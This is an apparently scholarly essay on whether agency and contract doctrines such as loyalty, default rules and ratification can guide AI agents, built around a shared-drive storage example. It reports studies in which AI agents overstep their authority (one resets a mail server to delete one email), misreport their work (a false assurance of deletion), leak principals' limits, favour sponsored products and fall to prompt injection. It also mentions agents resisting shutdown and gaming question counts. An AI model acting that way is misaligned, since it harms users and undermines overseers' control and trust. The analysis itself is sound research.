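Orenstein owed the trust no loyalty. Posner observed that a fiduciary could not have taken advantage of the trust's ignorance, however careless the trust was, because a fiduciary must "treat his principal as if the principal were he". An agent is a fiduciary in this sense. Section 8.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Section 8.02 bars the agent from taking a material benefit from a third party for what it does on the principal's behalf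 or through its position, unless the agent is open about the benefit and the principal consents.

These rules save the principal a great deal of drafting. Without them, someone who hires a buyer would have to think of every way he can profit at her expense, including commissions, gifts, discounts on his own purchases and payments for information about her, and forbid each one. Section 8.02 instead requires the agent, who knows about the matter, to raise it. In the storage supplier example, the user does not need to write "do not favour your developer's products", because a loyal agent would either ignore the connection or tell her about it and ask.

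Loyalty therefore makes vague instructions safer to give. A principal can safely leave her agent wide discretion over means if she knows it will use that discretion for her benefit. Its judgement may still disappoint her, but she does not have to check each choice for a hidden interest.

### Proposals to build AI systems as fiduciaries

Several writers want AI systems to meet this standard. Like Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, Nay (2023) starts from the comparison with incomplete contracts in *Law Informs Code*. Lawyers deal with gaps in contracts partly through standards, which people learn to apply to situations nobody foresaw. One of Nay's examples is fiduciary duty. He proposes training AI systems on legal reasoning and data to teach them such standards. He also thinks law is a more legitimate source of values than a developer's own ethics, because democratic institutions produce it, though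 he accepts that it partly reflects who has held power.

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, propose a procedure for designers and auditors. The designer must study the setting in which the system will work, identify its principals, and assess their best interests before she can make it loyal to those interests and suitably careful. Identifying the principals is harder than it sounds because the team-drive agent may serve the user who typed the instruction, the employer who pays for the agent, and an administrator who set its limits. Their interests can diverge.

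Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that a conversational system designed to seem attentive and personal invites the trust people give a doctor or lawyer, so its makers should accept similar duties. If a company that takes money from payday lenders offers advice about small-business loans, its chatbot should disclose the funding. The chatbot should also keep what users tell it confidential, and it should not prolong conversations at the expense of their mental health. To the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer, Erickson replies that a hammer does not advise people about their whole lives, and that the duty can in any case fall on the companies. Erickson presents the paper as a provocation and reports no experiment.

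Erickson's fiduciaries include parents and doctors as well as agents, and they would fill gaps differently. A guardian decides what is best for a child, whereas an agent carries out what the principal wants. Erickson sees the danger of a system that overrules its users and suggests that it act as an adviser, for example by discussing vaping and warning of the risks instead of refusing. That is reasonable for advice, but "best interest" gives too much licence to an AI agent that takes actions. An agent that judged its user's old emails to be bad for her concentration could delete them out of loyalty. Agency law avoids this by requiring the agent to be obedient as well as loyal, and to interpret its instructions as the principal would.

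### Five duties as entries in a log

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns fiduciary duties into tests that a computer can score. In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a language model negotiates for a simulated principal over things like refunds, medical bills or the sale of a bicycle. The principal gives it a mandate with two thresholds. For example, the model may accept any refund of 100 dollars or more, must ask about anything between 80 and 100, and must never accept less than 80. It is also given private information, such as a deadline or a bank balance. In 30 per cent of situations, the principal raises the lower threshold partway through.

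The opponent is a program that follows fixed rules, so it is the same for every model. If the model reveals its principal's limit, the opponent offers exactly that amount and does not change its offer. There are 252 situations, each played under seven tactics, which include claims of false urgency and requests for unnecessary information. Some opponents also hide instructions to the model in their messages, an attack known as prompt injection.

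The table gives the check for each duty and the range of results for 17 models that anyone can download.

| Duty | What the program checks | Range across the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | An agreement worse than the principal's current limit | 1–26% of negotiations |
| Obedience to authority | Accepting terms without asking where the mandate requires it, or sharing a protected document without approval | 2–23% |
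| Confidentiality | Telling the other side the limit (the program also checks for other secrets) | 2–80% |
| Candour | Asking the principal to approve an amount the other side has not offered | 0–27% |
| Diligence | Taking the dispute to a higher level when an institution refuses to move | 7–75% of the cases that called for it |

Liu's main measure, faithful success, uses only the first three duties. It requires reaching the right outcome, which is sometimes to walk away, without a breach. The models achieved this in 6 to 75 per cent of negotiations, while a simple program written to follow the rules achieved it in 92 per cent. Counting completed deals would have hidden much of the problem, because 48 per cent of the models' agreements involved at least one breach.

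Most models stayed within the limit far more often than they kept it secret. In one negotiation over an internet bill, the best-scoring model told the company that its client would settle for 165 dollars but would complain to the authorities if she got less than 145. The company gave her 145. Adding one sentence that stated the limit eliminated everything a rule-based negotiator would have won above it.

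A human negotiator would not need to be told to keep the client's lowest price private, since it goes without saying that one does not help the other side. The models could presumably have explained this if asked. Yet adding a checklist of fiduciary duties to the prompt did not significantly change faithful success on the one model Liu used to test remedies. A software guard blocked almost all unauthorised agreements but did not prevent disclosure, because it did not inspect messages.

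The results need some caution because Liu did not test the frontier models that companies run only on their own servers, ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, and used a much harsher opponent than today's language models usually are. The benchmark's loyalty check is also narrower than the legal duty. It detects agreements below the limit, which a careless agent could produce, and no model had anything to gain from the other side. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence about carelessness with a principal's secrets and very little about self-dealing.

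### Good faith and loyalty on the team drive

The AI agent must report honestly what it did. If it frees 40 GB and buys another 10 GB, saying "I freed 50 GB" would mislead the user about a monthly charge. If she replies, "Great, so the build files were enough?", the agent must correct her, even though she has not asked about the bill. Posner regarded it as a form of opportunism to leave a partner's mistake uncorrected when correcting it takes no effort, and an agent has less excuse for doing so than Orenstein did.

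Loyalty bars the agent from choosing its developer's storage for the developer's sake, or a larger plan than the release needs because the supplier offers a referral credit. The agent may buy the developer's storage if that is the cheapest suitable plan, but it must tell her about the connection and, if it can reach her, get her consent first.

The archive is a harder case. Deleting the colleague's videos would save the user money and give her the space she asked for, and the agent owes her loyalty. The colleague is neither the agent's principal nor a party to a contract with it. A loyal agent still has a reason to leave his videos alone, because deleting them could damage the user's standing at work and make her or her employer liable. But this protects him only as far as his interests affect hers. If nobody would ever trace the deletion to her, loyalty alone would give the agent little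 reason to keep the videos. The agent needs another reason to respect his files, such as the limits on its implied authority or a direct duty not to harm other people.

### Choosing between two loyal options

Once the agent has set aside the tainted purchases, it can still buy a small plan from an unconnected supplier or stop at 40 GB and report. It could make either choice honestly and entirely for the user's benefit. This suggests that good faith and loyalty only rule out bad motives and don't determine what a well-meaning agent should do, which is most of what an AI agent needs to know.

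The objection is partly wrong, because an agent's duties cover more than its motive. The agent must also be diligent and pass on information the principal would want, which is why Liu included candour and diligence. If the user is at her desk, stopping quietly at 40 GB would be a failure of loyalty in this wider sense. The agent has to tell her about the shortfall and the storage option while she still has time to choose.

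The objection succeeds when the principal is out of reach. An agent could still use Posner's formula, the terms that the parties would have negotiated, but it would then be predicting her wishes, and the rules on presumed wishes have better safeguards for that. Good faith and loyalty are more useful as a filter that an agent applies before any other test, to remove choices and convenient readings of an instruction that serve somebody other than the principal. If several reasonable readings remain and the agent notices that the one it favours benefits its developer, it should want stronger evidence for that reading.

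Such a filter would be of little use if nobody could detect an AI agent's motives. A court can question someone like Orenstein about what he believed, and his answers are at least evidence, but a language model's account of its reasons may not match what produced the choice. Unlike courts, evaluators can run the same task many times and change only who profits, so that the developer owns the storage supplier in half of the runs and has no connection with it in the rest. If the agent chooses that supplier noticeably more often when the developer owns it, the agent is using the silence for the developer's benefit, whatever reason it gives.

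## Choose the default that makes the right person speak: default rules and asking

Good faith and loyalty leave the AI agent on the team drive with two honest options, buying a small storage plan or stopping at 40 GB and reporting. Lawyers often settle such choices in advance with default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law, a buyer must pay when and where she receives the goods. A party who wants a different date has to raise the subject.

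A default therefore affects who speaks as well as what happens when nobody does. AI agents have defaults too, whether or not their developers thought about them. One agent might buy storage unless its user has forbidden it, while another might buy it only with the user's permission.

### Two ways to choose a default

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner drew the main distinction, between majoritarian and penalty defaults, in a 1989 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. A majoritarian default is the term most parties would have agreed on, so only people with unusual needs have to write their own. A penalty default is a term that one side would not want, which gives that side a reason to speak up and replace it, revealing something the other side did not know.

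Ben-Shahar (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, illustrates the difference with a lease that omits the rent, where similar properties cost between 3,000 and 5,000 dollars a month. A court using a majoritarian default would set a reasonable rent, perhaps 4,000 dollars. A court using a penalty default might set 3,000 dollars if the landlord had drafted the lease, because he could easily have included a figure and should do so next time. Ben-Shahar thinks the choice should depend on why the gap exists. A majoritarian default suits parties who wanted to avoid the work of drafting, and a penalty default suits a gap that one side could easily have filled.

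### The miller's broken shaft

The classic example of a penalty default is much older than the term. In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), decided by the Court of Exchequer, a broken crankshaft stopped a mill in Gloucester. The millers used the carriers Pickford & Co. to send the shaft to engineers in Greenwich, who needed it as a pattern for a new one. Pickford's clerk promised delivery the next day, but the carriers' neglect delayed it. The mill stood idle for several extra days, and the millers sued for the lost profits.

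Baron Alderson ordered a new trial and said the jury should ignore those profits. He held that someone who breaks a contract must compensate for losses that follow in the usual course of things, or that both sides could reasonably have contemplated when they made the contract. A late shaft would not usually stop a mill, because the miller might have a spare. These millers had no spare, but Alderson found that they had not told the carriers. If the carriers had known, they might have negotiated special terms about damages, and "of this advantage it would be very unjust to deprive them".

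Ayres and Gertner read the rule as encouraging a miller to disclose that he has no spare shaft, which only he knows. If carriers had to pay for every loss, he could keep quiet and still recover his lost profits, and the carrier would handle his shaft like any other parcel. Under Alderson's rule, he can't recover those profits if he keeps quiet, so he has a reason to mention the stopped mill and, if necessary, pay more for a guarantee. The carrier then knows which parcel to hurry.

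The rule is a penalty only for customers with unusually large losses. Most customers lose little from a delay and would presumably rather pay an ordinary price for ordinary cover, so the rule is majoritarian for them. Ben-Shahar mentions an argument by Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell that the two theories are different ways of looking at a single approach. The theory also doesn't make the right default easy to identify. In a reply to a critic, Ayres accepted that the best rule can depend on subtle differences in the parties' contracting costs.

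The law report is also inconsistent about what the carriers were told. According to its statement of facts, the millers' servant told the clerk that the mill had stopped and that the shaft must go immediately. Alderson treated the carriers as knowing only that the shaft was broken and that its owners were millers. A penalty default works only if people can tell what counts as having spoken. An AI agent usually has a written record of what its user told it, but the meaning can still be unclear. The user of the team drive mentioned Friday's release but did not say that it would fail if the agent freed only 40 GB.

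### Who has the missing information?

Ayres and Gertner were writing about contracts, so any lesson for AI agents is an inference. The miller knew everything that mattered, but the user of the team drive does not. She knows what she would accept, while only the agent knows that the build files total 40 GB and that the next large item is a colleague's archive. The agent can describe the problem in two sentences, and until it does, she cannot give instructions about it.

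This suggests setting the default against the agent, so that without an answer it may not buy the storage or delete the archive. The agent has no profits to lose, but its developer has trained it to finish tasks, and under this default it can finish this one only by asking.

### Gaps left on purpose

Ben-Shahar writes mainly about gaps that parties leave because they could not agree. He argues that neither kind of default suits such a gap, because both supply a definite term and so remove the veto that each side meant to keep. If a seller insisted on 1,000 dollars and a buyer on 800, a court that sets the price at 900 imposes a term that neither accepted.

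Robert Scott, in a 2003 article that Ben-Shahar discusses, argues that courts should not enforce such agreements, so that the parties can rely on informal methods such as reciprocity. Ben-Shahar objects that either side could then walk away from everything they had settled, which would discourage both from investing in the deal. He proposes letting each side enforce the agreement, but only on the open terms most favourable to the other. The buyer can insist on the sale if she pays 1,000 dollars, and the seller can insist on it if he accepts 800.

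He points to a California case, *Ontario Downs Co. v. Lauppe* (1961), in which a seller agreed to sell 16 of his 450 acres for 50,000 dollars and left the location to be agreed later. When the seller backed out, the court let the buyer enforce the sale for whichever plot the seller designated, rather than cancelling the deal or choosing a reasonable plot itself.

Suppose the user had written, "Clear the drive, but we're still arguing about the old videos." By analogy with Ben-Shahar's rule, the AI agent should clear everything except the videos, because neither side of the argument could object to that. Doing nothing until they had settled the argument would waste the clear part of the instruction.

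Ben-Shahar also compares defaults to the settings in a computer program. Some settings start with the value most users want. A designer could start others with a value most users would reject, to make them reveal their preferences. Others have no starting value, so the program stalls until the user clicks a button. An AI agent that stops to ask uses this last kind, but unlike most programs, it can explain why the choice has come up.

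### Can one default suit everybody?

Somebody still has to decide which matters call for a question. Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, doubt that a central body can write many good defaults. They distinguish rules, which specify in advance what to do, from standards, which leave a court to judge afterwards. "Report defects within 90 days" is a rule, and "give reasonable notice of defects" is a standard. No single deadline suits both wheat and machines, because wheat spoils. The people who drafted the Uniform Commercial Code and the *Restatement of Contracts (Second)* could not learn enough about every trade to write a rule for each.

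The drafters mostly turned to standards instead. Schwartz and Scott call this a mistake because any two companies can write "behave reasonably" into a contract for almost nothing, but arguing in court about what was reasonable is expensive. Commercial parties therefore contract out of these standards where the law lets them.

They have more confidence in judges, who must apply a rule across many trades and cannot keep using one that businesses persistently reject. The rules that survive need little local knowledge. To award damages based on the market price, for example, a court needs only that price and the contract price.

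A developer who sets one default for millions of users is in a similar position to those drafters, though Schwartz and Scott do not discuss AI. "Ask before spending more than 50 dollars" would be too loose for a student and too tight for a purchasing department. "Use good judgement" is easy to write but leaves disputes over what it requires for later. "Ask before destroying something you cannot restore" should suit far more users, because the agent needs to know only whether it can undo the act.

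Users and employers can supply the local rules. Schwartz and Scott describe franchise contracts that list many specific duties and then add a promise of "best efforts". A court can infer the parties' goals from the list and use them to judge conduct the list does not cover. Similarly, if a team gives its AI agent a few concrete rules about the drive, a general request to be sensible becomes easier to interpret. But Schwartz and Scott limit their claims to contracts between businesses. Businesses read default rules and draft around them, and many users of AI agents will do neither.

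### Whoever owns the asset decides

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that because contracts cannot cover everything, it matters who holds the residual control rights, meaning the authority to decide whatever the contract leaves open. These rights belong to whoever owns the asset. If a printer has agreed to print 10,000 copies of a book and the publisher then wants 2,000 more, the owner of the printing press decides whether to run them.

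Their theory concerns who should own the asset. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's summary, ownership should go to the party whose unwritten decisions affect the joint profit more. If that party is the agent, the best solution may be to sell the firm to the agent.

For an AI system, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take "selling the firm" to mean giving it the full human goal instead of a narrow reward. For example, a system that tags photos on a social network might also earn reward when the network grows and lose it when the press reports an offensive tag. This advice is about training, and following it would let the system decide more for itself.

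For a single instruction, residual control leads to the opposite conclusion, although neither pair of researchers draws it. The user gave the AI agent access to the drive but no ownership, so the decisions her instruction leaves open still belong to the people who held them before. The agent should ask the user, or whoever controls her employer's budget, about the storage. It should ask the colleague or the company about the archive, as under implied authority.

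The right to decide is of little use to someone who lacks the facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to choose, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. If the agent asks "May I remove some old media files?", the user has formal authority, but the agent has in effect made the decision by describing the files so vaguely. A proper question would name the archive and its owner, explain that deletion may be permanent, and mention the 20-dollar alternative.

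### When is it worth asking?

An agent cannot tell from control rights which questions are worth an interruption. It needs to weigh the interruption against the loss that asking might prevent. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and none of these theorists applies it to AI agents.

Let *p* be the chance that the user wants the act, *L* the loss if she does not, and *c* the cost of asking her. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, it pays *c* and avoids that loss. Acting without asking is therefore better only if

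(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose a question takes one minute of the user's time. If an unwanted act would waste five minutes of her time, the agent should go ahead only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that she wants it. If an unwanted act would waste ten hours, the agent has to be more than 99.8 per cent sure.

The formula assumes that the user answers correctly, that waiting causes no loss beyond the minute, and that the agent estimates *p* accurately. The last condition is the hardest to meet when the possible loss is large. If that loss is 600 minutes, an agent that estimates *p* at 99.9 per cent should act, but if the true figure is 99 per cent, the expected loss is six minutes, compared with one minute for a question. Nobody can judge a new user's wishes that finely from a one-line message, so in practice the agent should always ask when the possible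 loss is large.

The table uses invented figures to apply the formula to the team drive when the user is at her desk. At 40 dollars an hour for her time, a wasted 20 dollars counts as 30 minutes, and cancelling the storage plan adds five minutes. The archive figures assume the colleague could film the videos again in ten hours.

| Act | Chance that it is wanted | Loss if it is not | Expected loss without asking | Result |
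|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the build files | 99% | 5 minutes | 0.05 minutes | Act |
| Buy storage | 90% | 35 minutes | 3.5 minutes | Ask |
| Delete the archive | 50% | 600 minutes | 300 minutes | Ask |

The 50 per cent for the archive is far too generous, but the result would be the same at 99 per cent. If the colleague cannot film the videos again, the loss cannot sensibly be measured in minutes. The first assumption also fails for the archive, because the user cannot answer correctly on the colleague's behalf.

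Small acts need care because their risks add up. Suppose the agent plans 20 minor changes, each with a 10 per cent chance of being unwanted and a loss of five minutes if it is. The expected loss from each change is half a minute, too little to justify a question. The expected loss from all 20 is ten minutes, and the user could probably check a list of them in two.

Asking prevents less of the loss if the user approves things without reading them. If she would say yes to half of the acts she does not want, for example, asking prevents only half of the loss, and under the formula the agent should then ask less often. The arithmetic is correct, but it is a poor guide for a designer, who should make the questions fewer and clearer or have the agent keep a copy of whatever it deletes.

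If nobody can reach the user before Friday, the second assumption fails, and the agent has to compare buying with not buying. Suppose she would lose 600 minutes if the release failed. Buying risks 35 minutes if she doesn't want the storage, and not buying risks 600 if she does, so buying has the lower expected loss even if there is only a 6 per cent chance that she wants it. Comparing expected losses is much too permissive as a rule about authority. An agent that thought she would probably refuse could not rely on the German rule about presumed wishes, even if buying had the lower expected loss.

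### Treating silence as refusal

These arguments support a default that the agent must ask before taking any costly or irreversible action the user has not authorised. When an action is cheap and easy to undo, such as choosing a seat, the agent can treat the user's silence as permission.

The majoritarian default about asking can be the same as the cautious one, even when most users would be happy for the agent to go ahead. Suppose 95 of every 100 users want a certain deletion, the other five would each lose 600 minutes, and answering a question takes one minute. A user who did not yet know which group she would be in would expect to lose 30 minutes if the agent went ahead and one minute if it asked, so she would presumably want it to ask.

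Mistakes are also easier to notice under the cautious default. If the agent stops unnecessarily, the user sees an annoying question, answers it, and may add a standing permission. If the agent deletes files she wanted to keep, she may not notice for months, and the agent learns nothing about her wishes in the meantime.

Evaluators deciding whether to trust an AI agent would learn more from which acts it asks about than from how often it asks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, speculatively, that a strategic system's willingness to seek human input could be a sign that it shares human goals, because a misaligned system has more to lose from being corrected. But they point out that a system could exploit a simple count by asking mainly about acts where it expects agreement and not asking about the rest.

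### Does a default teach anything to users who don't know it?

A weakness in the theory of penalty defaults is that the rule in *Hadley v. Baxendale* gives a miller a reason to speak only if he knows the rule. Ben-Shahar accepts that the standard theories depend on parties who can anticipate the default, since parties who can't anticipate it cannot be expected to opt out of it or reveal what they know. A miller who has never heard of the rule loses his profits. Likewise, a user who does not know that her AI agent stops before spending money finds on Friday that the release has failed.

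People do sometimes behave as if they knew the law. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a field experiment in which Yair Listokin estimated that buyers value a seller's silence about warranties much as if the legal default warranty applied. But that default is close to what most buyers would expect, so they could have assumed it without knowing the law. A penalty default is designed to be a term that somebody would not want, and that person is more likely to be surprised by it.

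The objection is less serious for an AI agent than for a court, because a court applies the default after the loss, while an agent can explain it beforehand. If the user is available, she learns from the agent's question that it will not buy storage or touch other people's files without approval, even if she has not read about the default.

The objection still holds when she is away, because the explanation then arrives too late. The agent can address this by asking earlier. Measuring the build files takes seconds, so the agent on the team drive could do that as soon as it receives the instruction, find that it will be 10 GB short, and ask about storage before the user leaves her desk. An agent that first deletes everything it can and discovers the shortfall on Thursday night has missed the easiest time to ask. For obstacles that appear only later, the developer could state the default when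 the user first connects a payment account.

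## The case that these doctrines do not carry over to AI agents

The doctrines in the previous sections developed around people such as shipmasters, auctioneers and managing directors, who can agree to act for somebody, own property, lose a job and answer a claim in court. An AI agent can do none of these things, so some lawyers conclude that rules written for human agents are of little use for AI agents.

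If the sceptics are right, the doctrines may fail to settle who pays when an AI agent oversteps, and may also be useless to the agent in deciding what to do. Most of the sceptics' arguments concern payment, but several also apply to the agent's decision.

### A program is an instrument

The *Restatement of Agency (Third)*, the source of the American test for implied authority, excludes AI agents from its definition of an agent. In a comment on section 1.04, which Kolt quotes, the American Law Institute states that a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The section limits both roles to individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. DeMott, who led the drafting, compared such software in 2006 to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.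 On this view, a user whose AI agent buys storage has bought the storage themselves, using a complicated tool.

Kolt also quotes scholars who support the Institute's position. Anthony Bellia argued in 2001 that treating bots as agents with actual authority would produce a relationship "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent", since bots carry out their programming without exercising judgement. Shawn Bayern (2021) thinks agency law "needlessly complicates" the response when an algorithm does something unexpected. A court would have to work out what authority the software had, and the rules that make agents personally liable would have nobody to apply to.

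Simon Chesterman (2021) argues that agency law stops being useful where AI is most troublesome. A principal can often escape responsibility for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. The person harmed can then sue the agent, but if the agent is software, there is nobody left to sue.

Not everyone agrees. Kolt points out that the Institute cited only one article, from 2000, to support its comment, and that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule later. Matthew Scherer (2018) replied that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to defy their instructions. Bellia's description also fits current AI agents poorly, because an agent that weighs deleting an archive against buying storage is doing something much like exercising judgement. Chesterman's argument, however, does not depend on the software being simple, and it becomes stronger as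 AI agents act more independently.

Even if the Institute is right, its comment covers only whom a court should hold responsible. A fax machine cannot exceed its authority, so comparing an AI agent to one does not help decide how far the agent may go when it has full access to a drive and a one-line instruction.

### Who controls the AI agent?

Agency law assumes a principal who gives instructions and an agent who follows them. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that no such pair exists with AI agents. One company trains the language model, and another may run it. A developer connects it to tools and writes its system prompt, standing instructions that the user usually does not see. Then the user types her request. All these parties influence what the AI agent does, but the user can see and change only her own request.

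An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, shows how the legal roles change from product to product:

- A customer who asks an airline's own AI agent to book a flight is a third party dealing with the airline.
- A blogger who uses a coding tool to update her site has no agent, because the tool works in her name.
- An author whose literary agency uses AI agents to pitch her book does have an agent, but it is the agency.

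The draft considers whether the literary agency's software could at least be a subagent. It rejects the idea because a subagent must answer personally to the author and put her interests before the agency's. Software has no assets to pay a claim, and its developer's instructions override hers. According to the draft, the only plausible solution is for the company to be the agent and take full responsibility for what its AI agents do.

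Someone would then owe the duties, as if the user had hired a firm to clear space on the team drive. But providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability or send disputes to arbitration, so a user might win on the question of status and still recover very little.

### Four duties without a single bearer

Cheong and colleagues test AI agents against four duties that human agents owe, and argue that they fail all of them.

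**Loyalty.** A human broker may be tempted by a commission, but his employer cannot directly shape his reasoning, whereas a provider shapes an AI agent's reasoning through training and the system prompt. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. That test provides evidence about self-dealing that Liu's negotiation benchmark could not. But complete loyalty to the user would be dangerous, because the AI agent would ignore its provider's safety rules whenever the user asked.

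**Disclosure.** An agent must tell the principal what she would want to know, which requires it to know what it has done. In tests by Shapira and colleagues (2026), an AI agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a memory file, but they remained in the text of the session. Costs are also hard to disclose in advance, because the price depends on how much text the model processes. In another study, that amount varied up to thirtyfold between runs of the same coding task.

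The law judges an agent's care by what a reasonable agent in the same role would have done. Licensing exams, malpractice cases and insurers have developed this standard for surgeons and brokers, but no comparable institutions exist for AI agents. Benchmark scores rank models but don't show which mistakes a competent one might still make. Some mistakes would fail any standard. For example, one AI agent tested by Shapira and colleagues reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.

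Obedience requires an agent to follow lawful instructions, refuse unlawful ones and know who is giving them. In the same tests, someone got administrator access by copying the owner's display name in a new channel.

The examples are alarming, but Cheong and colleagues chose them to illustrate failure, and they accept that the findings may change within a year. Failing to meet a duty also does not show that the duty does not apply. Human brokers breach their duties too, and courts respond by enforcing those duties. The argument about divided control is more durable, because better models would still have a trainer, a developer and a user with different interests.

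### Nothing to lose

The human worker in the vase example is careful partly because she would face consequences for breaking the vase. Kolt argues that such pressures, namely incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on AI agents.

Incentives such as commissions and penalties work on people who care about their own money. Designers could perhaps make an AI agent care about money, but Matthew Oliver, a philosopher whom Kolt quotes, objects that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm through incompetence, whereas the problem with human agents is more often motive. A bonus would not help an AI agent recognise that a folder holds the only copy of someone's files.

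Monitoring is difficult because AI agents can work faster than people can follow, and a user who checks every step gains little from delegating. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they have the same weaknesses. Kolt accepts that the technology also has advantages, since an AI agent can record its actions automatically and researchers can run experiments on it that would be impossible with a person. In the team drive example, the employer would probably learn more from a complete log than from interviewing a human assistant.

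Enforcement means ending the relationship, imposing a legal penalty, or letting the agent's reputation suffer. The user can easily disconnect an AI agent from her storage account, though Kolt warns that shutting one down may be costly if a business depends on it, or difficult if it resists. Fines and damage to reputation have no obvious effect on software.

### What happens after an agent oversteps

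The human doctrines can use vague words such as "reasonable" because, after the agent acts, a court can decide whether the agent exceeded its authority, the principal can approve the act, and an agent who was wrong may have to pay.

A court can still examine the user's messages, decide what they conveyed, and give judgment against a company or a person. Disputes over a 20-dollar subscription will rarely reach court, but evaluators can apply the same test to thousands of recorded runs.

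The rule on later approval also carries over to AI agents. In law, a principal can ratify an act that her agent had no authority to do, and the act is then treated as authorised from the start. She must know the important facts and accept the whole transaction. If the AI agent buys storage without authority and reports the cost, the user can approve the purchase by keeping the plan, but she cannot keep the storage and refuse the bill. One could object that only a legal agent's acts can be ratified, but the user's decision would settle the matter in practice.

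The user cannot excuse the deletion of the archive by ratifying it, because the loss is her colleague's to forgive. Under section 7.04 of the *Restatement*, a principal who ratifies a wrong is liable for it, so her approval could give him another person to sue. Evaluators should count an unauthorised purchase as overstepping even if the user later approves it. Otherwise an AI agent that buys without asking and hopes for her approval would score as well as one that asks first.

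An agent's liability for exceeding its authority does not carry over to AI agents, at least in its original form. A human agent who exceeds his authority may owe the principal for her loss, or owe the seller if the principal is not bound. This compensates whoever suffered the loss and gives the agent a reason to be careful. An AI agent has nothing to pay with, so somebody else has to provide the compensation and have the reason to be careful.

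Kolt suggests looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. If the AI agent deletes the archive, the employer could have restricted its access to other people's files, and the developer could have required confirmation before permanent deletions. The user, who typed one line, could have done the least to prevent it. Kolt also draws on section 7.05, which makes a principal liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule could apply to companies that design and deploy AI agents, whether or not the software legally counts as an agent.

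Proving which company was at fault may be hard. Cheong and colleagues point out that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a harmful act resulted from poor testing, recklessness or a deliberate trade-off. They suggest strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for certain kinds of harm, and presumptions against the party that holds the evidence. They are less hopeful about the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs within the scope of employment, because courts ask whether an employee was pursuing personal purposes, and software has none. One could equally conclude that everything an AI agent does on the job is within the scope of employment, which would make the rule simpler to apply but harsher on employers.

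### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows that a company can be held to what its software tells a customer. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, according to the law firm Lerners, but Moffatt did not read it.

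Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt claimed 880 dollars. The airline argued that Moffatt had not followed the correct procedure, and it denied responsibility for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this denial to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", in a passage quoted in Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected that idea and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

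He awarded $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, he found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. According to Business Law Today, Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another.

The tribunal looked at the airline's own care, so it never had to decide what the chatbot believed or whether Air Canada had authorised its answer. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Bayern and Chesterman would want this result, since treating the software as an instrument prevented the airline from shifting the blame to it.

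The decision has limited weight, however. It came from a tribunal rather than a court, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". It also concerned wrong information given to a customer, so Moffatt's position resembles that of a third party dealing with a user's AI agent, such as a storage seller who receives a misleading message from it. The decision is less helpful to the user herself, whose claim against the provider may depend on terms of service that she accepted.

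### Can a rule guide an AI agent that cannot pay?

The main reply to the sceptics is that a legal test can be a good guide to conduct even if nobody can sue the one who follows it. Kolt takes this approach, using agency law as an "analytic lens" without claiming that it applies directly to software. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, develop it into a research programme with three sources for design:

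- **Legal rules.** An AI system would avoid fraudulent claims when marketing a product, for example, whether or not the law of fraud applies to it.
- **Legal methods.** Techniques that judges use to interpret unclear texts could help a system interpret its own instructions.
- **Legal concepts.** Agency law could be a blueprint for limiting a system's authority and deciding when it should ask for clarification.

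They state that none of this requires legal personhood for AI, and that it neither focuses on allocating liability nor replaces regulation.

This answers the argument from section 1.04, because a definition of who can be a legal agent does not prevent a developer from training a system to behave as a good agent would. But *Legal Alignment* is a survey and research agenda, so it cannot show that systems trained this way behave better. Its main argument for using law, the legitimacy of democratic lawmaking, is also weaker for agency doctrine than for a criminal statute, because judges developed much of the doctrine and a private institute wrote the *Restatement*. Kolt and colleagues also argue that real disputes have tested legal rules and made them more specific, which is perhaps a better argument for using agency law.

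In response to such proposals, Cheong and colleagues argue that when a human agent owes a duty of care, a court uses it to measure judgement the agent already has. But somebody has to build caution into an AI agent beforehand, so the standard becomes "a design specification". If designers had to anticipate every case, they would face the problem of incomplete instructions again.

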